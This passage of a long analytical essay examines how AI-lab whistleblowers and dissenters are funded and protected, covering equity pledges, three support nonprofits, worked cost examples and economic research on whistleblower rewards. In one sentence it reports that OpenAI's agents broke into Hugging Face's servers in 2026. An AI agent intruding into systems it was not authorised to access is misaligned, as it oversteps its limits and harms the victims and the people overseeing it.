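- The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity, together worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they bind nobody.

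TechCrunch estimated that the matching shares would be worth about $53 billion at $95 a share, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged. That average implies that longer-serving employees pledged about two-thirds of the stock. If one of them pledged $5 million and the matching shares went to the same charity, it would receive $20 million in total, enough to replace one of the larger stakes in the example above. A $1 billion replacement fund would take less than 1% of the roughly $144 billion that the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth together on 23 November.

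Very little of this money can help a dissenter soon. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some of the stock is in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction immediately and choose recipients later, with no deadline for paying out. US tax law penalises grants from these accounts to individuals, so a donor would normally have to go through a charity to help a former colleague. That charity would have to show that paying one person millions for lost shares served the public and not just the recipient.

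### Paying critics with the companies' own stock

Anthropic's employees may be the donors most likely to sympathise with a dissenter, since some of them share her fears about AI. But their donations depend on the success of the company she is criticising. Between 19 and 23 November, the fall in the share price alone cut the estimated value of Anthropic's charitable commitments by $12 billion. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

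What a dissenter says could cost donors far more than paying her would. Suppose her evidence of an unsafe model led investors to value Anthropic's shares 10% lower. The commitments would lose about $14 billion, and a $20 million payment to her would add less than 0.2% to that loss. A donor who planned to spend his shares on malaria nets would have an altruistic reason to hope she stayed quiet, though a donor who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone might gladly accept the loss.

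Who controls the shares also matters. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so if the fund gave a grant to one of Anthropic's critics, the company would be paying for attacks on itself. Anthropic does support some causes that could restrict it, and has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But a company can favour regulation of its whole industry without wanting to fund accusations against its own managers. Employees have more independence once they have transferred their shares to a charity, though the company can influence when that happens. For years OpenAI did not let staff donate their equity, and it allowed them to only in November 2025, after growing frustration among current and former employees (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*).

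The older donors have a related problem. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was another early investor. Both have therefore had a financial interest in Anthropic, while they might support critics of Anthropic or of its rival OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this influenced Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents. Still, OpenAI could raise the connection whenever a group they fund publishes something damaging, and the complaint would be hard to dismiss if a fund supported OpenAI's critics more readily than Anthropic's.

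A replacement fund could reduce the conflict by selling donated shares as soon as the rules allow and investing the proceeds elsewhere. Trustees with no AI stock could then apply the same published criteria to employees of every company. But the fund would lose its protection against a rising share price. If it sold $1 billion of Anthropic stock and the price then rose tenfold, it could replace the stakes of only five people instead of 50. If it kept the stock, it could still cover all 50, but its ability to pay them would depend on investors' confidence in the company they had left.

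## Whether support reaches less visible employees

Most of what outsiders know about AI dissenters comes from people who made the news. Less visible employees, who have no public following and no contacts among donors or journalists, rarely appear in these accounts. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 long-term safety staff had left within months, which gives a rough idea of how many people may be missing. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten people who had left and quotes public criticism from only one, Jan Leike.

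The other nine may have stayed quiet for reasons other than fear, and Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left for Anthropic that month, said publicly that a lack of support for safety research was not why he was leaving. Others may have agreed with OpenAI or had a better offer. Anyone who left before late May, when OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, may have signed a promise not to criticise it. Some people also speak out later. Todor Markov, one of the ten, joined 11 other former employees in a 2025 court brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring plan.

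A complaint may even stay out of public view because a manager fixed the problem. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises people inside AI companies, has collected case studies of AI and tech whistleblowers. It found that in most cases the person raised the concern internally first and usually went outside only after that failed.

Kokotajlo's estimate also covers only well-paid researchers in one field at one company. Nobody appears to have made a similar count of infrastructure engineers or the contractors who rate and label data for AI models.

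### Three organisations that take requests from strangers

Employees who aren't publicly known can still ask for help from the three nonprofits covered in AIWI's guide. All three offer whistleblowers free legal advice and may pay some of their costs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, set up the AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund. Psst.org, also founded in 2024, helps people in tech and government who have noticed something wrong but may not want to become whistleblowers. The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in many sectors since 2017.

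Most of the terms below come from AIWI's profiles of the three, *LASST*, *Psst.org* and *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*.

| | LASST fund | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | AI employees, contractors and other insiders, past or present, and their supporters | Current and former tech insiders | Anyone reporting wrongdoing, whatever their job |
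| Country | US legal issues only | Worldwide, or US and UK (AIWI's pages differ) | Worldwide |
| Legal costs | Yes | Yes, with limits on outside lawyers | Yes |
| Living costs | No | During legal proceedings | Short term |
| Therapy and security | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides | LASST, case by case | Psst, case by case | Staff, then a three-member committee |
| Known funders | Survival and Flourishing Fund (to LASST as a whole) | Silicon Valley Community Fund and unnamed individuals | MacArthur Foundation, Future of Life Institute, Knight Foundation and others |
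| Budget | No public figure for the fund | No public figure | $738,000 for the year to June 2026 |
| People helped | No public figure | No public figure; about 100 requests in its first year | 79 in 2025, from 556 requests |

LASST's overall finances give only an upper limit on what its fund could spend, because LASST also pays for court briefs and for research into AI and biotechnology. Lucido's summary of LASST's 2024 tax filing shows revenue of $756,000 and assets of $668,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave LASST another $150,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*.

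AIWI helps people choose between organisations. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets employees ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. AIWI's *Contact Hub* warns that a conversation with AIWI about where to seek help is not legally privileged, so it could be disclosed in a later court case. The guide does not give AIWI's budget, funders or number of users.

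All three nonprofits can turn down any case and choose how much to pay. The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* states that "no whistleblower can reasonably rely on the availability of any support services in advance". An employee deciding whether to speak therefore has to guess her chance of getting help, and only The Signals Network publishes enough to inform that guess.

### What The Signals Network's figures reveal

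The Signals Network received 151 requests and supported 40 people in 2024 (The Signals Network, 2025). The following year it received 556 requests and supported 79 people, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). The number of people supported nearly doubled, but the share of requests that led to support fell from 26% to 14%. Some requests presumably came from people who needed only a referral or had no whistleblowing case, so these percentages are not quite acceptance rates. Still, demand has clearly outgrown the organization's small staff. Another 220 people asked for help in the first three months of 2026, and The Signals Network admits in *This is a wake up call* (2026) that it cannot help them all.

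Few of the people The Signals Network supports work in technology. Its *2025 in focus* puts tech and AI at 11% of the year's cases, or about nine people. AIWI's hub reports that tech made up a third of the network's roughly 40 cases in an earlier year, or about 13 people. If both groups define tech the same way, the number of tech workers receiving help fell while the total number of cases doubled.

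The whistleblower protection programme also has little money. The current budget sets aside $105,000 for it, excluding salaries and consultants. That is about $1,300 per person if the group helps as many people as it did in 2025, though staff lawyers' time is worth much more to some clients than a grant. ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc* shows that the group spent $243,000 more than it took in during the year to June 2025, after a deficit of $673,000 the year before. In mid-2025 it considered cutting the programme and its fund, according to The Signals Network's *289% increase in 2025!* (2025).

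The selection process may also disadvantage junior employees. The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund* explains that the legal director's team first assesses an application's global, human, financial and public interest impact. If the executive director approves, the team passes it to three members of the group's boards, who decide at their discretion. Fame is not a criterion, so a little-known employee can qualify. But a senior manager who has seen a whole scandal can show its impact more easily than a junior engineer who has seen one worrying spreadsheet.

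### How Psst combines separate disclosures

Psst's founders designed their service for people who hold only a small part of a story. Co-founder Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer, used to run The Signals Network's protection programme. In CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), she recalls three whistleblowers with information about how Meta moderated posts about the war in Gaza. Each had a different piece and worked separately with a journalist or a civil society group, and "the story never came out".

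Psst runs an encrypted store called the Safe, where employees can deposit information. An employee first answers questions meant to stop her using a work computer or network. She then writes down what she knows and can ask Psst to notify her if someone else deposits something similar. If that happens, she can speak to a lawyer in confidence and decide whether to go further. Several colleagues can then approach a journalist, regulator or member of Congress together, which makes it harder for their employer to single one of them out. In August 2025 Psst's staff still matched deposits by hand and planned to automate the process, according to Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

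Psst received roughly 100 requests in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Those 55 produced at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away, so for now Psst mainly provides legal advice.

Matches will stay rare until many more employees know about the Safe, because a match needs at least two deposits about the same problem. Suppose five people at a company know about a problem and each has a 2% chance of using the Safe. The chance of a match is then about 0.4%. If each person's chance rises to 20%, the chance of a match rises to about 26%. Awareness seems low. AIWI reports that AI insiders often tell it no specialised support organisations exist, even when they are already filing a disclosure.

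### Whether the LASST fund is still open

Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed on 3 April 2026, lists LASST's fund as inactive, while AIWI still presents it as open to applicants. The directory gives no reason, and it seems to be wrong about AIWI's guide, naming Psst.org as its parent organisation. But AIWI says it last changed its own list in November 2025, so that list could be out of date.

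LASST itself was operating in 2026. In March, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) advertised a talk by Whitmer as LASST's president and chief executive. LASST accepts gifts through its page on a donation site, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, but the work it describes there does not include the whistleblower fund.

Neither the directory's label nor AIWI's older listing is enough to establish whether the fund still makes grants. An employee can reasonably write to LASST for advice, but it would be risky for her to hire a lawyer on the assumption that it will pay. If the fund has closed, AI employees have lost the only one of the three that specialises in AI safety, and would have to compete with whistleblowers from other fields for support from the other two.

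### A junior engineer in California

Suppose an engineer eight months into her first job at an AI company discovers that her team left bad results out of a safety report. She isn't sure the omission matters, so she describes the general problem to an expert through Third Opinion. The expert thinks it could be serious. The engineer then writes a few lines to LASST or Psst from her own phone and a new email account, without attaching any documents.

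A lawyer at either organisation could speak to her confidentially and for free. This may be the most valuable help she gets, because she can still avoid mistakes. The lawyer could explain which disclosures California law protects and warn her not to copy files.

If she reports the problem and the company dismisses her, she will need a lawyer for longer. According to AIWI's guide, legal fees in a retaliation case are usually $20,000 to $200,000. If its fund is open, LASST does not require proof of financial need, but it prefers to reimburse clients for costs they have already incurred. The Signals Network prefers to pay future costs and considers a person's assets. Psst could contribute to rent and therapy during the case.

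She may struggle to find a law firm even if she has the money. *How to Stay Healthy and Well* is a first-person guide on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who says the leader of an AI lab threatened them. Large firms kept turning the writer away because an executive from the lab had already consulted them, which created a conflict of interest. The writer believes the lab did this deliberately, which is hard to verify, but consulting the firms for ordinary reasons would have created the same problem. A smaller firm eventually took the case, and the writer was paying for it out of savings, with no income and no equity to sell. An engineer without lawyer friends would probably depend on one of the nonprofits for a referral.

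None of the nonprofits offers to replace her salary or shares. Suppose she loses $800,000 in unvested shares and $150,000 in pay, and owes $120,000 in legal fees and $5,000 for therapy. Even if the nonprofits paid all the legal fees and therapy and gave her $20,000 towards rent, they would cover $145,000 of a $1,075,000 loss, or about 13%. If she won a claim that the dismissal was illegal, a court could order the company to pay her more.

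### A contractor who rates model outputs

A contractor in Texas who rates a chatbot's answers for $20 an hour has much less to lose. She has no shares, and six months without work would cost her $20,800 in wages. A grant of $12,000 for living costs would cover more than half of that. But The Signals Network's entire $105,000 programme budget could replace six months' wages for only five people like her.

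LASST accepts contractors, and The Signals Network has no rule about employment status. Her chances of support depend largely on what she wants to report. If her supervisors tell raters to approve dangerous medical advice, she has a safety concern that could interest all three nonprofits. If they refuse to pay her for training time, LASST's fund would not cover the case, and the other two would look for a wider public interest. A union or a government labour agency would usually be a better place to take a pay dispute.

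She could not count on the $12,000 before speaking out. If she had a 14% chance of receiving it, in line with The Signals Network's 2025 figures, its expected value would be only $1,680, or about two weeks' wages.

Less visible workers can instead seek help from unions and labour regulators, as some of the people who rate Google's AI answers did. In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied these raters, had laid off more than 200 of them the previous month during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of the raters had been organising with the Alphabet Workers Union, and two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles retaliation against workers who organise. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, not Google, employed the raters. The layoffs alone don't prove retaliation, since GlobalLogic may have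 needed fewer raters. It is unclear whether any whistleblower fund helped them, but many probably had a labour complaint rather than a secret to disclose.

### A data worker in Nairobi

A worker who labels AI training data in Kenya has fewer options. LASST's fund covers only legal issues in the United States, so it would not pay for a dispute with his employer in a Kenyan court. The Signals Network takes cases worldwide. AIWI's profile of Psst also describes it as global, but the Contact Hub lists only the US and UK for it. GIJN found that Psst worked only in English, which many Kenyans could manage but which would exclude many data workers in Latin America.

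At $2 an hour, he would lose about $2,100 in wages over six months, which even a small fund could cover. His bigger need is someone who knows Kenyan employment law. When Psst can't help someone, it tries to refer them to a lawyer in their own country, and The Signals Network can help find outside counsel. But the seven support organisations in AIWI's hub are mainly American or European, and none specialises in the law of a country in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

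Workers in his position have sometimes received substantial help. Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor that also labelled data for OpenAI. Sama dismissed him in 2019 after he organised colleagues to demand better pay and conditions. TIME published his story in 2022, and he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya the same year, with backing from the British legal nonprofit Foxglove. AIWI's guide also includes him among the people its listed organisations have supported, but it does not identify which organisations helped him or what they paid for.

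Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that Motaung could sue Meta in the country in September 2024, five years after his dismissal. But the funds help mainly with short-term costs and, according to AIWI's guide, do not typically pay long-term living costs. Motaung also became well known through TIME, so his case is little evidence of what a moderator with the same complaint but no press coverage would have received.

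### Whether safety researchers get preference

The largest sums have gone to people who worry about the long-term dangers of AI and have contacts among donors who share that worry. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project raised $4.49 million in 2025, about 43 times what The Signals Network has budgeted this year for its whole protection programme. LASST's fund covers only AI safety, and its founder has ties to the same donors. He was general counsel of the American arm of Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation for effective altruist projects, according to his Manifund profile. A moderator with evidence of bad working conditions would probably find it much harder to meet such donors.

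But donors gave the AI Futures Project that money for its research, not to compensate a dissenter. Help with individual cases is a fairer comparison, and there the preference is much weaker. Government made up 26% of The Signals Network's 2025 caseload, the largest share of any sector its report names. Psst's first case concerned Microsoft's contracts to supply AI to oil companies. Psst later helped Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, who accuses Meta of ignoring security flaws. AIWI's hub also includes WHISPeR, which gives free legal representation to national security whistleblowers, so it might suit someone worried about military uses of AI.

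People with labour complaints can also get free information. The Tech Worker Handbook offers guidance on legal, media and security questions to everyone in the industry, and specifically mentions warehouse workers, custodians and content moderators. It can help a worker prepare, but it does not cover legal fees.

It is harder to judge whether support reaches employees who object over copyright. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the New York Times in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law when it trained ChatGPT. He had a national newspaper's attention, and the writers and publishers suing OpenAI had an interest in his evidence. It is unclear whether any donor or fund supported him. He died the following month, at 26, so there is no later career to compare with those of the safety researchers who left OpenAI.

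Employees who dissent over safety therefore seem to have an advantage mainly in finding money for their next job. It is unclear whether the funds also favour them when choosing cases. Answering that would require comparing the acceptance rates of safety, labour, copyright and military cases with similarly strong evidence, and none of the three nonprofits publishes these rates.

### Help that leaves no public trace

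Defenders of the funds can reply that outsiders are bound to underestimate the funds' reach, because they offer confidentiality. Of the 79 people The Signals Network supported in 2025, 78 remained anonymous. The one who went public was Victoria Flores, a former commander in a Californian sheriff's office. Counting only public cases would have missed everyone the organization helped from the tech industry.

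If each of the roughly nine tech clients had the same 1 in 79 chance of becoming public, the chance that all nine would stay hidden would be about 89%. So a year without a news story about a fund helping an unknown AI employee is almost no evidence that none was helped.

Support also helps some employees who never dissent. The Signals Network's report describes clients who decided to wait or not to proceed after receiving advice. An engineer who learns that her evidence is weaker than she thought may say nothing and keep her job. The advice has helped her, but she won't appear in a list of whistleblowers.

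However, the two nonprofits that publish figures cannot have helped large numbers of AI workers in secret, because their totals include anonymous clients. The Signals Network helped 79 people in 2025, and only about nine of them came from tech, which includes far more companies than the leading AI labs. Even if all nine had worked at Anthropic, they would have been fewer than one in 100 of its employees. The 100 requests Psst received came from people in both tech and government. LASST, private lawyers and friends with money may have helped others, but nobody has counted those cases.

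The three nonprofits could show whether their support reaches contractors and workers abroad without naming anyone. They could combine several years of cases and publish totals for broad groups, such as contractors or people outside the US and Europe, along with the number in each group who asked for help and did not get it. A yearly table of every case by job and country would be risky, since an employer might recognise the only data labeller from Kenya.

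## Whether lower costs lead more people to speak

Support can reduce what dissenters lose without leading more people to dissent. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement before anyone had discussed paying him, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic without any known replacement offer. To find out whether people are more likely to speak when they have less to lose, researchers have to compare similar employees who would lose different amounts by speaking. Economists have done this for workplace safety complaints and for fraud, but apparently nobody has for AI companies.

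### Softening the loss of a job

Unemployment benefits make dismissal less costly for workers, including those with no public profile. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in these benefits in the United States, employees filed more complaints about their workplaces with the safety regulator. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so many of the extra complaints presumably had substance. The effect came mostly from firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where staff had more reason to expect retaliation. This suggests that fear had been keeping people quiet.

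The principle probably holds at AI labs too, but the amounts are very different. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, or $11,700 over six months, which is about 2% of what an OpenAI engineer on $1.15 million a year earns in that time. For a contractor who rates chatbot answers at $20 an hour, benefits might replace half her wages. A modest fund is therefore much more likely to change the contractor's decision than the engineer's.

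Workers can also look up their unemployment benefit before they complain, whereas a dissenter has to wait and see whether a donor will help. People who resign voluntarily usually can't claim benefits, so the finding applies best to employees who want to complain and keep their jobs, and it is weak evidence about public resignations.

### Paying people to expose fraud

Rewards go further than benefits because they can leave a whistleblower better off than if she had kept quiet. The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are much easier to win in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, than in most other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) used this difference to test whether the prospect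 of money encourages employees to expose fraud. They read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to work out who had first exposed each one. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others.

Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so they checked other explanations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely than others to expose fraud. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, but accounting for this left the healthcare effect about the same size. Frivolous lawsuits were also rarer in healthcare, though one would expect more of them if rewards mainly attracted opportunists.

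In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, which had a stronger design, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied three appeals court decisions that, at different times, raised the rewards available in some judicial districts but not in others. They compared more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012 and found that a district received 6.9% more lawsuits after its rewards rose. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have raised the problem inside the company first. Higher rewards thus led somewhat more people to speak, and their accusations seem to have been at least as good as before.

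Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees who exposed fraud under their own names were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered, but there were only 17 such employees. Dey and colleagues found milder consequences in records for up to 1,168 whistleblowers. They compared each whistleblower with someone of the same gender and similar age who held a similar job at the same firm. Over the ten years after they blew the whistle, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a loss of at most $6,500 a year. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for 21 years. But the income figures are medians for the neighbourhoods where people lived, so someone who lost half her salary and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

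If an OpenAI engineer on $1.15 million lost 8.6% of her pay, she would be about $99,000 a year worse off. $140,000 would cover that loss for 17 months but would do almost nothing to replace her unvested shares. Rewards can be far larger. In three settled cases that Dyck and colleagues examined, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Sums like these could tempt even a well-paid AI researcher, and they come from the company that broke the law. A donor could hardly match them. The New York bill that would share fines with AI whistleblowers is closer to these rewards than any grant is.

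### What recognition adds

There is less evidence that honours and attention encourage employees to speak. Dyck and colleagues also studied whether exposing fraud helped people's careers. Half of the financial analysts who exposed fraud were already on a magazine's list of star analysts, compared with 9.8% of the other analysts covering the same firms. Exposing the fraud did not make them more likely to be promoted. Of the journalists who broke a fraud story, 18% had a better job within a year, compared with 10% of colleagues in the same position, but there were only 17 journalists in the group, so 18% is about three people.

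Journalists work for employers who want them to expose things, while an employee who speaks out usually exposes her own employer. An AI researcher may be somewhere in between, because her own lab may resent her but a rival lab or a safety nonprofit may value her more. Like the analysts, Jan Leike already had a reputation when he spoke out, as he was on TIME's list before he criticised OpenAI. In both cases, that reputation probably made speaking out safer.

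Recognition could also lead more people to speak by spreading information. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know about whistleblowing programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate. Regulators issue press releases partly to overcome this. An engineer might similarly learn from a magazine profile of a dissenter that there are lawyers and funders who help people speak out.

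### Losses and motives that money does not reach

Whistleblowers lose more than income. *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, a report from research by the organisational researcher Kate Kenny and colleagues, also describes the expense of speaking up, the time it takes and "intangible costs". Time may matter a great deal to an AI researcher who believes the next few years are decisive. A grant can pay her rent during a two-year lawsuit, but it can't replace the time she would have spent on her work. Kenny's work concerns people who have already disclosed something, so it can't show how many others kept quiet because they expected such losses.

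Someone who would report a danger out of duty may also hesitate if payment makes her look mercenary, an effect economists call crowding out. The legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested for it in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), using experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees, and found that offering a reward would reduce reporting in some cases. Their respondents were imagining what they would do, whereas Dey and colleagues measured real lawsuits and found an increase. Both results could be right, because people who sue for a share of the damages have already accepted that money is involved.

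AI dissenters seem more exposed to crowding out than the average fraud whistleblower. Many say they are acting to prevent a catastrophe, and some point to the money they gave up as proof. A $50,000 prize would cover only 1% of a $5 million loss but could still weaken that proof. Paying for a lawyer seems less likely to weaken it, since few people would blow the whistle to get free legal advice.

### Why more AI employees are speaking out

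Public dissent at AI labs has grown substantially since 2024. In June of that year, thirteen current and former employees signed the right to warn letter. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition in 2026 on pacing the most advanced AI development. The petition may have been easier to sign because, unlike the letter, it did not accuse anyone of silencing staff, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

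Donor support grew over the same period, but it may not have caused the increase, because much else about the industry changed too. The signatories also can't be compared with similar employees who had no prospect of support, because there was no such group.

For one thing, employees had more to be alarmed about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, and by November staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that their companies' strongest unreleased models could not be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for that account. People who think the danger has grown have a stronger reason to speak, even if they would lose just as much by doing so. Mills's sources were anonymous, so they could not have expected an honour or a new institute in return.

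Scarce skills give some employees protection that donors can't provide. In 2025, competition between labs drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi reports that this gives them enormous leverage over their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people. Scarcity is a better explanation for prominent researchers speaking freely than for a petition with more than 1,000 signatures, since the signatories can't all be irreplaceable.

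Share sales have let a larger group afford to lose their jobs, including many of the OpenAI staff who sold stock in October 2025. If wealth explained the rise in dissent, dissent should be most common among people who had been at a company long enough to sell. Anyone with the petition's list of names could roughly check this by comparing when signatories and their colleagues joined.

New laws may have helped, but mostly with other kinds of dissent. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or inside their company, but it does not protect posts on X. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially when states barred employers from firing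 people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 led more employees to expose fraud.

Signing also becomes safer as more people sign. Four people still working at OpenAI signed the 2024 letter, all anonymously, while 394 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition. Suppose OpenAI had been willing to dismiss two signatories each time, chosen at random, and each signatory had $5 million in unvested shares. If the four had signed by name in 2024, each would have faced a 50% chance of dismissal and an expected loss of $2.5 million. In 2026, the chance would have been about 0.5% and the expected loss about $25,000. The company and donors behave the same way in both years of this example, so the 99% drop in expected loss comes entirely from the larger number of signatories.

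The same thing happens on a smaller scale when one person speaks and others follow. Coxon's posts in September drew agreement from current Anthropic staff within a day, as Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI soon added warnings, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). OpenAI's leaders also helped prompt these warnings, since it is much safer to voice a fear that the chief executive has just voiced. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, note that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said only days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase.

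These explanations can all be partly true, but the form dissent has taken suggests that support was not the main one. Honours and grants go to individuals who stand out, usually after they leave. If these were the main attraction, named resignations should have grown fastest. Instead, by far the largest increase was in signatures on a shared petition, and most of the signers kept their jobs.

### Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon

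Employees who criticise their company and stay are a useful test because they have had less opportunity to collect support. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with him and, according to Stanciuc, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

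He seems to have suffered no formal punishment. Later that month he wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mills quoted that post on 24 November and still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead. Any shares he holds have kept vesting through the company's stock market listing. There is no sign that a donor or an honour influenced what he wrote. He received worldwide press attention but could hardly have planned for it, since he was replying to a colleague's resignation.

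Hubinger's case shows that a senior employee can say something very alarming without outside help, but it is a poor guide to what a junior engineer could say. He leads a team that would be hard to run without him, and much of his message matched the company's own. Anthropic's prospectus contained a similar warning, and his later post quoted Dario Amodei's essay in favour of slowing down. His admission that the company had no plan was awkward, but Anthropic tolerated it, perhaps because he also defended its intentions. Anthropic might have responded very differently if he had accused Amodei of lying about a safety test.

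### The OpenAI staff who opposed a political fund

OpenAI employees challenged their leadership more directly over political donations. In 2025, Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It supported candidates who opposed strict AI regulation and expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees criticised the giving as an attempt by company leaders to block regulation.

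*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a draft blog post about the company's political position. The published version stated that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on the company's Slack that he felt "terrible" that the fund had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of his decision only at the end of September.

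His message is unusually direct evidence that employees influenced the decision, because he wrote it to them and named their distraction as a concern. It doesn't prove that they forced the decision. Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March, so Brockman was already late when Kwon showed staff the draft. He had also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the fund's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside the company, but it had an interest in presenting the decision as a victory.

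Outside pressure was growing. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, says that the public had turned against AI and data centres, and that the fund was so unpopular that its support had become a liability. But some of the best-known pressure came too late to explain the June message. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and about 100 Democratic campaign workers published a letter against the fund in September.

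No donor appears to have paid for the staff protest, and nobody received an honour for it. Instead, a group of the employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's largest employee donors had also given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom Brockman opposed, and to groups backing him. Bores lost his primary in June. Leading the Future hardly needed Brockman's second payment, since it had $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

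There are no reports that OpenAI punished anyone for the protest, and nothing links it to the dismissals of October 2026. Employees who gave money to candidates also had legal protection, because California bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities. Sharing a test result with an outside evaluator is not as clearly protected. The episode shows that dissent over a leader's political spending could carry fairly little risk at OpenAI in mid-2026, and that high pay had turned some dissenters into donors.

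### Whether rewards draw critics out of the labs

Coxon gave up a job inside an AI lab, but Hubinger and the OpenAI staff still have theirs. If donors and magazines mostly reward people who resign, they could encourage critics to quit when staying would have given them more influence.

Insiders seem to have changed some decisions. OpenAI employees told Curi they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It then backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its policy positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi executives were also adapting to a political backlash. The employees may therefore be taking credit for a change that would have happened anyway. Still, former employees would have found it much harder to join the argument.

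People who leave a lab can try to influence AI companies from outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed. An employee could hardly have done that, though Coxon doubts that resigning achieved much. As a junior researcher, he probably had little internal influence to lose, whereas Hubinger would lose a research team and access to unreleased models by resigning.

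Critics who leave and critics who stay can also help each other. Coxon's resignation gave Hubinger an occasion to speak, and the public might have heard much less if every critic had stayed. Hubinger's agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a crank, and if every critic had left, no one inside could have confirmed that Coxon's fears were common.

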